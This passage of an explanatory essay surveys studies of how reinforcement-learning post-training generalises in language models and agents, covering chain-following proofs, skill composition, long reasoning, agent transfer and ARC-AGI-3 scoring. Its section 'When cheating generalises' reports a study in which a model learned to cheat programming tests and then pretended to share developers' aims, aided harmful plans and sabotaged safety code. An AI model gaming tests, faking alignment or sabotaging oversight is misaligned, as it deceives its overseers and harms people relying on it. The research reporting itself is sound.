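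These experiments separate the stages of training more cleanly than any study of a commercial model could, but the model was tiny and trained only on arithmetic stories. A large model's pretraining covers so much that it is hard to tell which problems lie at the limits of that coverage. To find them, Zhang and colleagues suggest choosing problems that the model fails on a single attempt but solves at least once in many attempts.

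### Why easy problems matter

Practice on problems of 17 to 20 operations helped little in that study. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves why this can happen in a simpler task. The model is given the links of two separate chains, each *n* points long, in jumbled order. It is also given a starting point on one chain and must name the point at that chain's end. It may write down any number of intermediate points, but its reward depends only on the final answer.

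The efficient solution is to follow the links one at a time. At first, the model has only a slight preference for stepping forward, and it sometimes jumps to a random place. After such a jump, it is equally likely to finish on the right or wrong chain. With a 10% chance of a jump at each step, a model that starts three steps from the end is right 86.5% of the time. Reducing the chance of a jump to 9% raises this to 87.7%, a difference that training can detect. Stepping forward more reliably is just as valuable from 100 steps away, but there the same improvement raises the success rate only from 50.001% to 50.004%, which barely changes the average reward.

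Ran-Milo and colleagues prove both halves of this. If a fraction *c* of the training examples starts within some fixed distance of the end, the model learns to step forward with probability at least 1 − ε after a training time of at most the order of

$$\frac{n^2}{c\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

It then does so from any starting point, including ones further from the end than any in training. If every training example starts at least some fixed fraction of the chain from the end, the model's behaviour barely changes for a time that grows exponentially with *n*.

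The proof covers a single-layer network with several simplifications, including a starting preference for the right direction. Ran-Milo and colleagues therefore also trained Qwen2.5-3B, an ordinary language model, on systems of equations and tested it on problems of complexity 15:

| Complexity of the training problems | Accuracy at complexity 15 |
|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% |
| 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
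| 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

They describe the first result as a complete failure to generalise, which seems too strong for 52.9%. The comparison with the last row is more informative, because a model that never saw a problem as hard as the test did far better than one trained only on problems that hard. The easy problems help because the model can solve them often enough to find a method that works at any length, not because they resemble the test more closely than the hard ones do. But training on very simple problems alone also failed, so the mixture has to include some that are fairly hard.

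### Longer chains and new combinations

A model that can combine skills it already has may be able to solve a problem that matches nothing in its records. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that reinforcement can teach models to combine skills. Their models learned to apply one made-up function to the output of another, and could then solve combinations that they had not seen and that the base model could not solve.

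In *OMEGA* (2025), models practised pairs of mathematical skills separately and often reached more than 69% accuracy on each, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that needed both skills at once. Accuracy also stayed near zero on most problems that called for a new kind of strategy.

The difference may depend on whether the model has already seen skills being combined. In *Select and Improve* (2026), the model solved chains of small algebra problems, each of which used the previous answer. Reinforcement on chains of three to five parts improved the model substantially if it had first studied some two-part examples. Without those examples, the same practice did not help, although the model could solve each part separately. *Select and Improve* notes that this finding is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

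Once a model can combine two things, it often goes further. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports the accuracy of four models on three-part problems after training on ordinary problems or on two-part ones:

| Model size (billions of weights) | Ordinary problems | Two-part problems |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 | 58.5% | 78.4% |

According to *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), training on tasks that combine skills also improves the individual skills, but training on each skill separately may not be enough for the combined tasks.

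The shape of the combination matters as well as its length. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studies models on Countdown, a game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. The models generalised to more numbers and to arrangements of operations not seen in training. They learned balanced arrangements, such as (a + b) × (c + d), before lopsided ones, such as a − (b × (c + d)), and some lopsided arrangements stayed unreliable even when they were no deeper than others the model had mastered.

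A long solution also puts the model in unfamiliar states because the text grows longer than any it produced in training. Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026) say in *Reasoning Cache* that with earlier methods, models stopped making progress once their reasoning reached about three or four times the training length, and that the text beyond that point tends to be repetitive. They instead have the model stop at regular intervals, write a summary of one or two paragraphs, discard the rest and continue from the summary, so that each stretch of reasoning stays within the length the model practised.

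Their model trained with a budget of 16,000 tokens. Raising the budget to 512,000 tokens at test time increased its accuracy on a mathematics competition from 40% to 70%. Summarising also helped the base model without any extra training, so reinforcement accounts for only part of the gain. People arranged the task so that each new state resembled an earlier one, as Charniak did by supplying a centred map.

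### A sound strategy that did not carry over

A model can also learn a good method and then fail to use it. Pang and Wang gave a model the code of a function that turns one string of digits into another, along with an output, and asked for two inputs that each produce it. For example, a function might replace each digit by its remainder after division by 5, so that both 2 and 7 become 2. Working backwards through the function one digit at a time is more efficient than trying complete strings until one works, which could take a million attempts for a six-digit string.

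Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 18 functions, with outputs of 4 to 6 digits, and tested on 6 others. When only the functions were new, it solved about 90% of the tasks and worked backwards in 85% of its replies. Four harder versions of the tasks had more answers, longer outputs, both, or functions whose output differs in length from the input. In the last three, the share of replies that worked backwards fell below 50%. Accuracy was 6% on functions that change the length. In most failures, the model kept trying strings until it ran out of tokens.

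Reinforcement had made working backwards likely in states like those in training, but the harder tasks were apparently different enough that the model followed another habit instead. It was able to use the right method, since it had done so on the familiar tasks, and the reward was not flawed, since the model had earned it without cheating. The model also seems to have chosen its method too early. Pang and Wang could predict the choice better than chance from the network's internal activity at the very start of its reasoning, before it had analysed the function.

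To fix this, the researchers replaced half of the training with tasks using functions that have only one possible input for each output. These tasks were less like the test, which always asked for several answers, and they weren't clearly harder. But they left less room for a lucky guess, so they rewarded working backwards more consistently. On the harder tasks, the new model worked backwards almost twice as often as the first model and was much more accurate, with similar results on familiar ones. It also averaged 39.8% on six ordinary mathematics benchmarks, compared with 35.9% for the first model and 35.1% before either kind of training.

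Raising the share of single-answer tasks to three quarters did not improve results further. The model worked backwards even more often, but it made more errors in doing so because it had less practice at finding several answers.

### Agents in unfamiliar environments

Language models increasingly act as *agents*, which take a step, read the result and decide what to do next. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained such agents in five text-based environments: online shopping (WebShop), answering questions with a search engine (SearchQA), crafting objects in a game (TextCraft), household tasks (ALFWorld) and moving around a grid (BabyAI).

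Within one environment, what the agents learned carried over well. After practising only on easy shopping tasks, an agent built on a model with 7 billion weights improved from 17.4 to 77.5 on hard ones. In the environments where an agent had not trained, the gains were much smaller. The table shows the change in score for agents built on that model:

| Training environment | Change in the same environment | Average change in the other four |
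|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.91 | +4.75 |
| SearchQA | +14.93 | +5.91 |
| TextCraft | +47.25 | +6.65 |
| ALFWorld | +65.44 | +3.13 |
| BabyAI | +21.79 | −3.23 |

The average over the last column is +3.44, compared with +3.32 for a smaller model. The individual results vary widely. Training on SearchQA raised the shopping score from 28.59 to 47.07, because the agent had learned to search for key details instead of pasting the whole request into the search box. Training on BabyAI lowered the same score to 10.25. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the agent came to rely on the list, which other environments don't provide.

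So the two search environments were similar in a way that mattered, though one is a shop and the other a quiz. The agents also made a mistake seen in Ghosh and colleagues' guessing task. In one example, an agent trained on household tasks kept repeating nearly the same search, even though it got the same results each time.

Further training in a new environment was more reliable than relying on transfer from an earlier one. An agent trained on WebShop and then on TextCraft scored 82.50 on TextCraft, slightly more than an agent trained on TextCraft alone. The first agent's WebShop score fell only slightly, from 86.50 to 86.32.

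### When cheating generalises

A checker that tests only the final answer will also reward a model that reaches it by a shortcut. When Zhang and colleagues gave part of the reward for correct intermediate steps, the model made fewer errors in the structure of its reasoning, and its accuracy on problems of 15 to 20 operations rose by 4% to 5%. In their arithmetic stories, shortcuts caused nothing worse than bad arithmetic.

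It can spread much further in a model that has read about human conduct. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, November 2025), researchers gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making a program exit early so that the tests appear to pass. They then trained it by reinforcement on real programming tasks where such tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to misbehave in tests unrelated to passing programming tasks, though no reward had encouraged it to do so. It pretended to share its developers' aims while reasoning about hiding different ones, cooperated with people who had harmful plans, and tried to sabotage code meant for safety research.

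Exiting a program early to cheat and lying about one's aims have almost nothing in common as sequences of tokens, but both deceive the people in charge, and human-written text often attributes both to the same kind of character. An update that made cheating more likely therefore seems to have made other bad conduct more likely too.

A further experiment supports this explanation. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misconduct disappeared. The rewards and the tricks were the same, so the difference must have come from what the tricks meant in that context. Ordinary safety training on conversations was less successful, because the model then behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved in some agentic tasks.

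The researchers had made it easy for the model to discover how to cheat, so the experiment doesn't show how often this would happen in normal training. It does show that a pretrained model's measure of similarity can lead it to apply a lesson in situations nobody thought to check, sometimes with unwanted results.

### Games with unknown rules

Testing how a model handles novelty requires tasks that resemble nothing in its training data, which is difficult to arrange for a model trained on much of the internet. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, describes an attempt to do this with games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, without words, numbers or familiar symbols. The player isn't told the rules or the aim and has to discover both by acting, which calls for the learning within an episode that meta-reinforcement learning tries to produce. The designers wanted each game to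 differ from existing video games and from the others in the set. As a check, they treated two games as probably too similar if one program could solve both while being at most half as long as two separate programs.

Humans can solve all the games. The score measures how efficiently a system plays compared with people who are seeing the game for the first time. *Schema* (2026), which describes a system for playing the games, gives the formula. Each level *l* that the system completes earns a credit based on *h<sub>l</sub>* and *a<sub>l</sub>*, the numbers of actions that the human and the system needed there:

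$$e_l = \min\bigl(1.15,\,(h_l/a_l)^2\bigr).$$

Later levels count for more. If the system completes the first *k* of a game's *L* levels, its score is

$$\frac{\min\bigl(k(k+1),\; 2\,(e_1 + 2e_2 + \dots + k\,e_k)\bigr)}{L(L+1)}.$$

Because the ratio of human actions to system actions is squared, a system that finishes every level with twice as many actions as a human scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. A very low score can therefore mean either that a system fails to finish levels or that it finishes them using many more actions than a human.

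In March 2026, the most advanced AI systems scored below 1%. In July, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reported scores close to the maximum for coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs as they work. Those scores cover only the 25 games the foundation has made public.

The scores don't establish that reinforcement learning caused this rise. The later models may also differ from the earlier ones in size, pretraining data and how long they reason before each action, and the foundation runs its own tests on games that it has not released. Measuring the effect of reinforcement learning would require testing the same pretrained model with and without that training, on the same games and with the same surrounding software.

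The scores also cannot measure how unfamiliar the games still were. The foundation believes that models had become familiar with its two earlier benchmarks, either by accident or by design. As evidence, it cites Google's Gemini 3, which used the benchmark's own numbering of colours in its reasoning although the prompt had not mentioned it. A company could have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, until every hidden test puzzle closely resembles one the model has practised. *ARC-AGI-3* describes language models without a reasoning stage as limited to memorisation and "interpolative retrieval" of patterns from their training data. Practising on so many similar puzzles would let a reasoning model succeed in much the same way.

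The foundation keeps 110 of the 135 games from general release for this reason. The high scores from July come from the other 25, as do the results of *Schema* and of *VISTA* (2026), which describes software that helps models reason about what they see. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* warns that two of the models it used came out after those 25 games did. Its experiments hid the names of the benchmark and the games, but a model might still recognise a game from how it looks and moves. It is unknown how well the same agents would play the withheld games.
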